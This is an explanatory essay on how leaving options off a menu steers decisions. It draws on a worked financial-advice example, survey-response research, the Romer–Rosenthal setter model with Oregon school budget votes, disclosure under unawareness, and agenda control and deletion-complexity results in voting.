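# Leaving options out: how the choice of alternatives steers a decision

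## What a menu is and what it means to leave an option out

People usually choose from a list that someone else drew up, such as the treatments a doctor names or the results on the first page of a search, rather than from everything they could do. Whoever draws up the list can influence the choice without saying anything false, by leaving an option out. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of this influence under names such as choice architecture, limited consideration and agenda control.

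A client has $50,000 in cash and a mortgage at 7 percent interest. She dislikes risk and does not expect to need the money for years. She asks a financial adviser what to do with the cash. The adviser offers her a stock index fund, a bond fund and a certificate of deposit (a savings account with a fixed term and a fixed rate) that pays 4 percent, and accurately describes the risks, returns and fees of all three. She takes the certificate, which earns her $2,000 in the first year. The adviser never mentioned that she could pay down the mortgage instead. That would have been just as safe and saved her about $3,500 in interest over the same year, and she would have preferred it.

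### The terms, applied to the case

The client is the *chooser*, the person or group that picks. The adviser is the *menu-maker*, the person, firm or AI system that decides which options the chooser sees. The closest established term in the research literature is "choice architect", which *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses for anyone who creates the environment in which other people decide. That term is broader, since it also covers someone who only rearranges a shelf. The menu-maker can be someone other than the person the chooser talks to, such as an adviser's employer that lets its staff discuss only three products.

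The *feasible set* holds every option the client could carry out, wise or not, whether or not anyone mentions it. It includes paying down the mortgage, buying gold, lending the money to her brother and investing in any of several thousand other funds. The *menu* is the three options the adviser put before her. An *omission* is the absence of a feasible option from the menu, whatever the reason, so calling something an omission does not accuse anyone. The *fallback* is what happens if she picks nothing. Here, the cash stays in a current account that pays no interest. With only the menu to go on, she is likely to compare 4 percent with no interest, which makes 4 percent look good.

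The client may not consider every option she sees. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a work on the theory of limited consideration, adds a step between the menu and the choice. Attention takes effort, so people examine only a few of the available options, called the *consideration set*, and choose from those. If the client skips the page on the stock fund, her consideration set holds only the other two options.

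In that theory, the consideration set contains only options from the menu. Real choosers sometimes add an option of their own, and the term as used here includes those options too. If the client remembers her mortgage, which the adviser never listed, it becomes part of her consideration set. If she then chooses it, she has made a *write-in*.

A menu can also bring to mind options that the chooser would otherwise have missed. Schwarz and Hippler (1990) give an example from 1977 in *Response Alternatives*, a review of how the answers printed in a questionnaire affect what people report. Survey respondents mentioned security as an important feature of a job 13 percent less often when they had to think of answers themselves than when they saw it on a list. Similarly, the adviser's client may never have heard of bond funds before the meeting. If so, the menu added them to her consideration set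 but did not bring to mind the options it left out.

Write *F* for the feasible set, *M* for the menu and *C* for the consideration set. An option *x* is an omission if it is in *F* but not in *M*. Let *x\** be the option the chooser would rank highest if she weighed the whole of *F*, and let *c* be the one she picks. Her loss is the value of *x\** minus the value of *c*. If *x\** is missing from *M* but she thinks of it anyway, it is in *C*, so she can pick it and loses only the effort of thinking. If it is missing from both, she bears the loss. Suppose that mortgage repayment is *x\** and that first-year interest is a fair measure of value. The client's loss is then $3,500 minus $2,000, or $1,500. The adviser also left out gold, the brother and the several thousand funds, but she lost nothing by those omissions because she would not have chosen any of them.

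### Four things that go by the name of omission

When people say an option "was left out" of a choice, quite different things may have happened. Suppose the client asks the adviser outright whether she could pay down her mortgage instead. What happens next depends on which of four things the adviser or the adviser's firm did.

The firm may have made the option unavailable. Suppose it also issued the mortgage and banned early repayment in the contract. The honest answer to her question is then no. The menu leaves nothing out, because repayment is no longer in the feasible set. Any criticism should be of the contract, since a fuller list would not have helped her.

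A menu-maker hides an option by knowing it is available and taking steps to keep the client from finding out. Her bank would still accept early repayment, for example, but the terms are in an appendix under a heading nobody would look for, or the adviser changes the subject when she raises it. She may then fail to discover the option even by asking, which is the ordinary way to learn of one.

An adviser who doesn't mention repayment, but would confirm that it's an option if she asked, has done less. She can undo the omission with one question, even a general one such as "Is there anything else I could do with the money?"

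An adviser may also simply not think of the mortgage, perhaps because, after years of selling funds, they see any cash as money to put into a fund. They will still say "yes, of course you could" if the client asks about the mortgage directly, but if the client asks an open question, they honestly can't think of anything to add. The client loses $1,500, just as if the adviser had kept quiet on purpose.

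Only the ban on repayment takes away the client's freedom to repay. In the cases of hiding, silence and oversight, she is still free to repay in the sense that nothing would stop her if she tried. How valuable that freedom is to her depends on how likely she is to think of repaying without help.

The difference between being free to do something and being likely to do it complicates a familiar test. Thaler and Sunstein defend libertarian paternalism, which Thaler and colleagues describe as helping people make better choices, "as judged by themselves", without forcing an outcome on anyone. An adviser who doesn't mention the mortgage meets the condition about force but fails the other one, since the client would judge herself worse off once she saw all four options. A menu-maker who points out that the client "could always have done something else" addresses only the condition about force.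 Whether the adviser also did something wrong is a moral question that depends on more than the client's loss.

Hiding, silence and oversight can all produce the same printed menu, with the same three products on it. To tell which one took place, an observer has to find out what the menu-maker knew and how the menu-maker would have answered a question.

### Why a list can mislead when every line is true

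The adviser said nothing false, but the client left with the false belief that the certificate was the best safe use of her money. She could have reached it by sensible reasoning. She had asked for advice about her $50,000, and she could expect someone trying to help to name the options worth considering. Since the adviser didn't mention repaying the mortgage, she could conclude that it was impossible or a bad idea.

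Schwarz and Hippler trace this kind of inference to the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by saying what is relevant and giving them the information they need. Schwarz and Hippler argue that survey respondents likewise treat the answers printed under a question as information from the researcher, and infer from them what the question means and which replies are appropriate. Survey researchers had typically treated the printed answers as a measuring device that respondents use to report opinions they already hold.

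In a 1985 experiment, researchers asked 132 people how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and others from a list that ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Of the people given the lower range, 16.2 percent reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5 percent of those given the higher range. Both lists covered every possible answer, so everyone could answer truthfully. Schwarz and Hippler attribute the difference to people assuming that the middle of the list was typical and, because they remembered their own viewing only vaguely, estimating from there. The size of the effect tells us little about financial advice, since estimating television habits is different from making a decision about $50,000. But the experiment does show that people draw information from a list as a whole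 that no single option states.

The grammar of a question can have the same effect. Mayr's *On the presuppositional requirements of alternative questions* analyses questions such as "Did John or Mary attend the party?", spoken with stress on each name. Anyone who asks this seems to take it for granted that one of the two came and the other stayed away. People usually notice that this excludes the possibility that both attended, but it also excludes the possibility that neither did. Similarly, when an adviser asks "Would you like the index fund, the bond fund or the certificate?", answering "None of them, I'd rather pay down my mortgage" sounds like a refusal to answer.

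How complete a list seems depends on who offers it and what question it answers. A restaurant's menu tells diners what the kitchen serves, and they don't take it as a judgement on other restaurants. A fund company's website implies about as little about other options. A doctor who says "there are three things we can do" implies much more, because the patient came for a judgement about the whole range of treatments. The client had asked about her money in general, not the firm's products, so she had reason to read the adviser's list as the patient would read the doctor's. The adviser could have prevented that reading by saying, "These are the products we sell, and there are other things you could do with the cash."

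The client may also simply not have thought about the mortgage while she had three brochures to read. In that case the list misled her by occupying her attention, and she holds no belief about repayment. In surveys, people rarely supply an answer that the questionnaire left out, even when it includes a box marked "other", which suggests that this outcome, or one that looks like it, is common.

Two measures help to distinguish whether each line of a menu is true from whether the menu as a whole is good. *Viability* is the share of options on the menu that would work, which is three out of three for the adviser's menu. *Coverage* is the share of the good feasible options that appear on the menu. If the good feasible options are the three products and repayment, coverage is three out of four. The client can check viability by going through the menu line by line, alone or with a second adviser,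 but she can't work out coverage from the menu alone because she needs to know which options were left out.

### What omission is not

Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond nudges*, divide the tools of choice architecture into those that determine what to present to people and those that determine how to describe it. Omission is the clearest case of determining what to present. Three better-known techniques remove nothing from the menu and instead change how the chooser sees the options on it. A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser does something, as when the adviser's form arrives with the certificate already ticked. Ordering influences choice through an option's position. Sunstein (2024) notes that viewers are more likely to choose a television station numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even though switching takes almost no effort. A decoy is an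 extra option that makes another look better by being worse than it in every respect. A client can in principle counter any of these three by studying the menu more carefully, but doing so does not help against an omission.

Tristan Harris, a practising magician who had worked at Google as a "Design Ethicist", gave the idea its best-known popular statement in a 2016 essay, *How Technology Hijacks People's Minds*. In the passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Harris argues that people defend their right to choose freely but overlook how menus they never questioned shape those choices "upstream". Magicians, he writes, give their audience "the illusion of free choice while architecting the menu", so that the magician wins whatever the audience picks. He says that people handed a menu rarely ask "what's not on the menu?", why they are getting these options and not others, whether they know the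 provider's goals, or whether the menu serves the need they came with or distracts from it. His example of distraction is an overwhelming array of toothpastes.

Any of the four questions would have helped the client. The question about goals might have revealed that the adviser earns a fee on each of the three products and nothing on a repaid mortgage, which would put the adviser in the same position as the magician. The question about her original need would have reminded her that she came for a safe use of her money, not a financial product. The toothpaste example shows that a long menu can be incomplete. Thirty certificates of deposit would also have left out repaying her mortgage. Harris offers no data in the passage for the claim that people rarely ask these questions. The comparison to a magician also fits only some menu-makers, because an adviser who never thought of the mortgage isn't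 tricking the client, though she still loses the same $1,500.

### Why some omission is unavoidable

Any menu a person can use leaves out nearly all of the feasible options, so requiring the adviser to list everything would not solve the problem. If the client considered only four uses for her money (the three products and the mortgage) and divided it among them in steps of $1,000, she would have 23,426 possible divisions. Reading them out at one a minute would take the adviser about 390 hours, and the feasible set also includes the gold, the brother and the other funds.

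In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), Sunstein argues more generally that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because every store, website and form has some design, and even the weather steers people. He thinks it is reasonable to object to particular cases. The same is true of omission. The adviser couldn't list everything, which excuses leaving out the gold fund, but this does not show that the adviser had to leave out the mortgage. Adding it as a fourth line on the sheet would have taken almost no effort.

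Anyone who complains about a menu therefore has to name the missing option and show that it mattered to this chooser. They also have to find out who left it out, which is often hard. The adviser picked three products from a list of perhaps forty that the firm had approved. The firm drew up that list from what fund companies offered to sell through it, so repaying the mortgage was not on it. The client can also narrow the menu. If she had opened the meeting by asking "which fund should I buy?", she would have ruled out repaying the mortgage before the adviser spoke.

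## How far a menu can steer a single chooser

The client in the last section lost $1,500 because her best option wasn't on the menu and she didn't think of it herself. The adviser may not have been trying to steer her. A menu-maker who was trying could have led her to choose an option she ranked even lower. How much lower depends on how many options exist, how many the menu-maker has to show, what the menu-maker knows about her, and which options she can think of on her own.

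### The worst option a menu-maker can get chosen

Suppose the client would rank ten uses of her $50,000 from first (repaying the mortgage) to tenth if she saw them all. A different adviser knows her ranking, must show her three options, and earns the largest commission on her eighth-best. Assume for now that she must take something and considers only what she is shown. The adviser offers her the eighth, ninth and tenth. She compares them without error and picks the eighth.

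The adviser could not have sold her the ninth-best option this way, because a menu of three would need two options she likes even less, and only one exists. In general, a menu-maker who must show *k* of *n* options can get an option chosen only if at least *k* − 1 others rank below it. This rules out the chooser's *k* − 1 worst options, so the lowest-ranked option the menu-maker can get chosen is number *n* − *k* + 1. With ten options and three places, that is the eighth-best.

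With each extra place on the menu, the worst option the menu-maker can get the chooser to pick improves by only one rank. If there are ten feasible options, that option is the sixth-best on a menu of five and the second-best on a menu of nine. If there are 1,000 feasible options and the menu has ten places, the menu-maker can get the chooser to pick the 991st-best. Real feasible sets are huge, so the length of an ordinary menu alone gives the chooser almost no protection.

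An adviser who drew three of the ten options at random would serve her much better. When *k* of *n* options are drawn, the expected rank of the best one is (*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1), which here is 11/4, or 2.75. If the ten options are lined up from best to worst, the seven that were not drawn fall into four gaps, one before the first drawn option, two between drawn options and one after the last. By symmetry each gap holds 7/4 options on average, so an average of 1.75 options rank above the best one drawn. With 1,000 options and ten places, random drawing gives an expected rank of 91, while a menu-maker who knew her preferences could get her to choose the 991st.

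How much a client loses by choosing a low-ranked option depends on how much the options differ. If the ten options are savings accounts that pay between 4.0 and 4.1 percent, choosing the eighth-best loses her less than $50 a year. She could die if she chooses the eighth-best of ten treatments for a serious illness.

### What the menu-maker has to know, and what the chooser can think of

Now suppose the client can also choose options she thinks of herself, and she remembers a savings account at a friend's bank, which is her fourth-best option. When the adviser shows her the eighth, ninth and tenth, she writes in the savings account and takes that. The adviser can no longer steer her to anything worse than the fourth, but can still steer her to any of the first three by showing it with two options she likes less. Only the best option she can think of protects her, so remembering the sixth and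 seventh as well would make no difference.

The adviser's knowledge matters just as much, because an adviser who doesn't know the client's preferences can reliably sell her only what she would have liked anyway. Suppose the adviser wants to sell the eighth-best of ten options but doesn't know how the client ranks the other nine, and so fills the remaining two places on the menu at random. The client will choose the eighth-best only if the other two are the ninth and tenth, which is one of 36 possible pairs. If the adviser wants to sell the fourth-best, the other two must come from the six options below it, which raises the chance to 15/36.

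Complete ignorance is an extreme case, however, and the adviser doesn't need to know the client's whole ranking, only two options she likes less than the one for sale. Some options, such as a fund with the same holdings and a higher fee, are worse for nearly everyone, so the adviser can use them without knowing anything about her. But she may notice that two of the three options are poor and wonder why they are there.

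A menu-maker's power over a single chooser therefore depends on both knowing the chooser's preferences and the chooser being unable to think of the missing options. Even an adviser who knows a client's ranking perfectly gains nothing if the client remembers an option left off the menu, such as the mortgage. If the client remembers none of the missing options, an adviser who knows nothing about her will still often fail. A salesperson with years of purchase records, or an AI system that has learned its user's preferences, can find the two options she would reject more easily than a stranger can.

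### Why a bad fallback helps the menu-maker

Most choosers can also turn down the whole menu and take a fallback, which works like a write-in that is always available. If leaving the cash in the current account is the client's sixth-best option, the adviser cannot sell her the seventh or eighth. A menu-maker therefore gains when the fallback is poor.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official cannot change the fallback and wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps out of a sincere belief in the schools. This section treats the electorate as a single voter, and the next covers voters who disagree with one another.

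Suppose the voter's ideal budget is 50, she likes a budget less the further it is from 50 in either direction, and the fallback is 20. She likes budgets of 20 and 80 equally, because each is 30 away from her ideal. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so any proposal from 20 to 80 passes, and the official proposes 80. With a fallback of 40, nothing above 60 would pass. As long as the fallback is below her ideal, the largest proposal that passes is twice her ideal, minus the fallback, so lowering the fallback by one unit raises the budget by one unit. If the fallback is 50 or more, the official cannot get a budget larger than the fallback.

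The exact figures depend on the assumption that a shortfall bothers the voter as much as an equal excess. The general result holds for any voter who has one favourite budget and, on either side of it, likes budgets less the further away they are.

At 80 the voter is no better off than if she had rejected the proposal, so the official keeps the entire gain from her agreement. She may know that 50 would suit her, but she cannot write it on the ballot, so the official has kept it out of her feasible set. The adviser's client is better placed, because once she thinks of repaying her mortgage, she can do it.

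Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on how good the old one was. But when the department controls the proposal, the worse the old bridge is, the bigger the replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would prefer something cheaper.

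The model also shows that a safeguard that seems stricter can let an official spend more. If voters must approve every dollar, the fallback is zero, and a voter whose ideal budget is 50 will accept up to 100. If the official may spend 40 without asking, she ends up with only 60. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same worry about "zero-base" budgeting, which Congress was then considering and which would have made government programmes justify all their spending from zero every few years. They argued that for a programme few legislators would allow to lapse, a fallback of zero could strengthen the agency that writes the proposal.

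### The Oregon school votes

Oregon's school districts made it possible to test the model. They could spend a certain amount without a vote but needed voters' approval to spend more. That amount, the fallback if a vote failed, grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. Fallbacks therefore differed widely between districts, and neither the current superintendent nor the current voters had chosen them. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, and in a few, failed votes closed them for months.

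Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the votes in 111 of these districts for the 1971–72 school year, controlling for income, the local tax cost of spending and the number of students per family. They estimated that the threat of closure took effect at a fallback of about $211 per student. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the threshold has a standard error of about $39, and districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed in ways the analysis did not account for.

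The numerical example fits the Oregon data less well above the threshold. In the example, a better fallback means a smaller budget, but in Oregon a fallback 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal about 1.8 percent higher. Ladha and colleagues note that the relation could be positive or negative once the official is unsure who will vote. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that a disastrous fallback raises spending, but weaker evidence for the unit-for-unit trade-off.

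The voters also seemed to misjudge the fallback. State aid, which averaged about $229 per student, would have reached the district even if they had rejected the budget. But Ladha and colleagues found that spending followed the pattern expected if voters did not know about the aid. The aid raised proposed budgets by roughly 30 percent and did not lower local taxes. If voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the closure threshold. Nobody asked the voters what they knew, so the evidence that they overlooked the aid comes only from the spending. If the inference is right, an official can gain when the fallback looks worse than it is, and whoever sets the menu has a reason not to describe the fallback.

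Officials also misjudged the voters. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Asking for $50 too much per student lowered the expected yes vote from an estimated 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent. Officials who lost seemed to learn little. Of the 42 whose first proposal failed, 16 resubmitted the same amount and three asked for more. A superintendent needs to know what voters will accept, just as the adviser needs to know the client's ranking, and many superintendents guessed wrong or gambled on a second vote.

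The most direct evidence comes from a change in Oregon law, a "safety net" that from 1987 to 1990 set the fallback at the previous year's spending or higher. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Stevens and Mason (1996) found in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* that in the years just before the change, large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

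Not every official behaves this way. Among 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts acted more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Rosenthal (1990) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. In the model, only one official can make a proposal, and a rival who could put 50 on the ballot would undo that official's advantage.

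### Can the chooser learn from what the menu-maker leaves out?

So far the client has taken the menu at face value. A warier client might treat gaps in the adviser's presentation as bad news, and economic theory gives her good reason to. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know the quality of their goods and can choose whether to reveal it. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

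Suppose a fund's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and its seller can prove the figure at no cost. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's fund was average, a 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by showing their proof. The silent sellers would then have funds of quality 1 to 3, averaging 2, so those with a 3 would gain by showing proof too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would follow. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers could infer that a silent seller's fund is a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

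A wary client takes a missing fact about a fund as a reason to doubt the fund, but takes a missing option as a reason to doubt the options that were offered. If the client notices that the adviser skipped mortgage repayment, they may suspect that the adviser left it out because it would beat the three products. A trusting client, as the last section described, would conclude instead that repayment was a bad idea. Which client is right depends on the adviser's motives, but both have already thought of repayment, so either can ask about it.

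People in experiments are less wary than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), some participants decided whether to disclose information to others. Receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so some senders did not disclose what they had. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments where only one attribute mattered. Senders often withheld bad news, and receivers stayed too optimistic about what was withheld. Practice or a warning might correct that kind of error.

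### Why silence tells an unaware chooser nothing

Better reasoning cannot help a client who has never thought of the missing option. Economists distinguish uncertainty from *unawareness*, in which a possibility has never entered the person's mind. A client who is unsure whether her bank accepts early repayment can guess at the odds and call the bank, but if early repayment has never occurred to her, she can't ask about it or find it suspicious that her adviser didn't mention it.

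*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows how this breaks the unravelling argument even when the buyer reasons cautiously. In its example, a product is of low or high grade and may also have a feature that makes a low-grade product worse and a high-grade one better. The buyer knows about grades but has never heard of the feature, and so values the product as if the feature were absent. Suppose, for illustration, that a fully informed buyer would order 2 units of the low grade with the feature, 4 of the low grade without it, 6 of the high grade without it and 8 of the high grade with it.

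A seller whose high-grade product has the feature explains it and sells 8 units instead of 6. If the product is low grade and has the feature, the seller certifies the grade, doesn't mention the feature and sells 4 units instead of 2. The buyer correctly infers the grade but doesn't consider the feature. If the buyer had known that the feature might exist, the seller's silence would have revealed that the product had it.

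Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this prediction experimentally and found only qualified support. Sellers disclosed information about a good with two dimensions of quality to buyers who knew of both dimensions in one condition and only one in the other. The overall results matched the theory, with unravelling only when buyers knew of both. But the difference arose because some sellers naively brought up the second dimension and confused the buyers. The theory says that sellers keep quiet to their own advantage, so the experiment does little to confirm that explanation.

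The client could suspect that every list leaves something out. She would be right, but an honest adviser's list also leaves out nearly everything, so the suspicion doesn't help her tell a good adviser from a bad one or judge how much better the missing option might be. At most it gives her a reason to ask whether there is anything else.

Unawareness also allows a subtler strategy than surrounding one option with worse ones. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) consider a manager who approves a list of purchases from which a procurement officer will later choose, once the needs of the task are clear. The officer always prefers a somewhat more expensive product than the manager does. Suppose the manager would set a limit of $80,000 if she knew the whole market, but the officer tells her only about products up to $70,000 and one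 at $88,000. If she sets the limit at $70,000, the officer will have nothing suitable for demanding tasks, so she may well approve the $88,000 product, which she would have refused had she known about the one at $80,000. Auster and Pavoni identify conditions under which the officer's best strategy is to hide the moderate options and reveal the extreme ones.

The officer gains because the manager's other choice has become worse, much as the school superintendent does. Auster and Pavoni point out that their model also describes an agent who decides which actions are possible, instead of which ones to mention. Leaving an option unmentioned has the same effect as removing it if the chooser would never think of it herself.

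She might hope that somebody else will tell her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) examines when anyone has a reason to. In its setting the roles are reversed, and the person who draws up the menu is the one who lacks awareness. A buyer, such as a homeowner planning to remodel, offers a menu of contracts to a contractor who knows more about costs than she does. If she hasn't imagined how expensive the work could be, high-cost contractors will tell her, because otherwise nothing on her menu would be worth accepting. If she hasn't imagined how cheap it could be, no contractor will tell her, whatever their own costs, because the news would make all of them look worse.

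Better-informed customers offer limited protection. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a monopolist that sells to a mix of aware and unaware consumers, and find that the firm is less likely to disclose information when a larger share of consumers is unaware. More precise targeting leads to more disclosure, because the firm can then inform the aware consumers without informing the unaware ones, such as a client who has never thought of repaying her mortgage.

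## Deciding which alternatives a group votes on

An adviser can change a single client's choice by omission only by leaving out the option she would have picked. Groups are easier to steer, because removing an option that would have lost can change which of the others wins, even if every member knows about the missing option and votes honestly. A committee member who remembers a missing option also cannot adopt it alone, as the client could, and many voting procedures don't let members add one.

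### Majority preferences can run in a circle

A committee of three has to choose one of three sites, A, B and C, for a clinic. Ruth ranks them A, B, C. Sam ranks them B, C, A, and Tess ranks them C, A, B. Ruth and Tess prefer A to B, so A beats B. Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, so B beats C. Sam and Tess prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) credits the idea of a majority cycle to Condorcet (1785).

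The chair can now get any of the sites chosen by leaving one out. Without C, A beats B. Without A, B beats C, and without B, C beats A. The winner always has a two-to-one majority over the other site on the ballot, so the chair can truthfully report that most of the committee supported the result. But the missing site would have beaten the winner by the same margin. If A wins, for instance, Sam and Tess would both have preferred C.

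Replacing majority voting with a cleverer method would not fully solve the problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It shows that no method can handle every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only how voters rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Under a method that did all this, removing C could not change the group's order of A and B, so a chair would gain nothing by removing losers. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), Livson and Prokopenko proved the full theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle.

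Cycles seem to be rare in public elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) cites a study of 147 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. All but one had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would have beaten every other head to head.

Other kinds of ranking produce more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes a collection that includes Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. Overall, 86 percent of its "elections" had a Condorcet winner, and another 8 percent had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to another, so there was a cycle. Among the city rankings, that share was about 35 percent.

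### Splitting the vote

Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, a menu-maker doesn't need a cycle. Imagine 100 voters with these rankings:

- 40 rank A first, B second and C third.
- 35 rank B first, C second and A third.
- 25 rank C first, B second and A third.

With all three options on the ballot, A wins with 40 votes. If the organiser drops C, its 25 supporters switch to B, which beats A by 60 to 40. If the organiser drops B instead, its 35 supporters switch to C, which also beats A by 60 to 40, even though 75 of the 100 voters prefer B to C. The organiser can therefore make any of the three options win without changing any voter's preferences.

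B is the Condorcet winner here, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options, and it wins if C is left out. Adding C to a ballot of A and B would improve the menu's coverage if C is a good option, but the option that 60 voters like least would then win.

Ranked-choice voting is meant to reduce vote-splitting. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until someone has a majority. In the example, they would eliminate C, and B would win. But a losing candidate's presence on the ballot can still change who wins, as it did in Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022.

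Nick Begich had about 54,000 first-choice votes, Sarah Palin 59,000 and Mary Peltola 76,000. Officials eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. If Palin had not been on the ballot, Begich would have won, because about 88,000 voters ranked him above Peltola and about 79,000 ranked Peltola above him.

Such results are uncommon. Graham-Squire and McCune cite a study of 170 ranked-choice elections. Removing one or more losers would have changed the winner in only two of them. The study covered only candidates who ran, so it can't show how often someone kept off the ballot would have changed the result.

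### Control by deleting candidates

In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is for the chair of an election to control the result by changing the election's structure, including by deleting candidates. They assumed that the chair knows every voter's preferences, and asked whether deleting at most *k* other candidates could make a particular candidate the sole winner. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added the case of a chair who wants to stop a particular candidate from winning but cannot delete that candidate.

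A voting rule is immune if deletions can never achieve the chair's aim. If they sometimes can, control is "easy" when a fast algorithm can always tell whether they would in a given election. It is "hard" when the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The table combines the results of both papers with those for Copeland and Llull reported in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) and those for maximin and Bucklin listed in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014).

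| Voting rule | Who wins | Making a chosen candidate win | Stopping a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first choices | Hard | Hard |
| Approval | The candidate whom the most voters approve of | Easy | Immune |
| Condorcet | The candidate who beats every other head to head, if there is one | Easy | Immune |
| Copeland and Llull | The candidate with the most points from head-to-head contests | Hard | Easy |
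| Maximin | The candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best | Easy | Easy |
| Bucklin | The candidate who first reaches a majority as lower choices are added | Hard | Hard |

No rule in the table is immune to a chair who wants to make a particular candidate win. As Hemaspaandra and colleagues note, any rule that elects an unopposed candidate has this weakness, because the chair can delete all the others.

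Under approval voting, a chair who can delete candidates can easily make a favourite win by deleting everyone with at least as many approvals. The chair can't make the leader lose by deleting rivals, because this doesn't reduce the leader's approvals. Similarly, a Condorcet winner remains one after rivals are deleted, because it still beats every remaining candidate head to head. These results assume that voters don't change their preferences or approvals when the ballot changes, but voters might approve of a mediocre candidate only after a better one is removed.

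Approval voting also loses its immunity when a group uses it to spend a shared budget. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) studies votes in which city residents choose local projects to fund. Under the most common rule, the city goes through the projects from most to least approved, funding each one it can still afford.

In their smallest example, the budget is 2. The projects could be a playground (three approvals, cost 1), a bridge (two approvals, cost 2) and a bench (one approval, cost 1). The city funds the playground first, can no longer afford the bridge, and so funds the bench. If an official disqualifies the playground, the city spends the whole budget on the bridge and has nothing left for the bench.

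The same calculation can help people whose projects lost. It gives the smallest number of rival projects that would have had to be missing for theirs to get funded, which shows how much the result depended on what else was on the ballot.

### What computational hardness protects against

Plurality is hard to control by deleting candidates because a deleted rival's votes may go to a stronger rival. With 30 rivals, the chair has more than a billion possible sets of deletions to consider. With two rivals there are only four, including deleting nobody, so this difficulty doesn't protect a short ballot. *Elections with Few Voters* shows that the difficulty can also disappear when there are few voters.

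Even on a long ballot, NP-completeness means only that some cases are hard, and the chair's own case may be easy. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call this perhaps the greatest worry about relying on hardness to protect elections. They point out that many hard control problems become easy if voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates lie along a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. Assuming the chair knows every vote makes the hardness results stronger, though, because if finding the right deletions is hard with perfect information, knowing less won't make it easier.

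A chair may also settle for deleting more candidates than necessary. In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) examine how close a fast algorithm can come to the smallest number of deletions. They find that fast algorithms can give only a weak guarantee when the goal is to make a candidate win under plurality. The gap between the guarantee and the minimum must grow with the number of candidates, unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong.

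All these results apply to deletions from an existing ballot. Writing the ballot from scratch makes the menu-maker's job much easier, because they can find one option that the favourite beats head to head and list only those two. With 30 rivals, this takes at most 30 comparisons. The method fails only if the favourite loses to every other option, like A in the plurality example, and so needs the votes against it to be split. Hardness therefore gives less protection to a committee whose chair drafts the agenda than to a large election in which officials must justify each disqualification.

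### The second face of power

Research on control starts from a known list of candidates, but some proposals never reach any list. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He thought that political opponents rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever defines the issues gains power.

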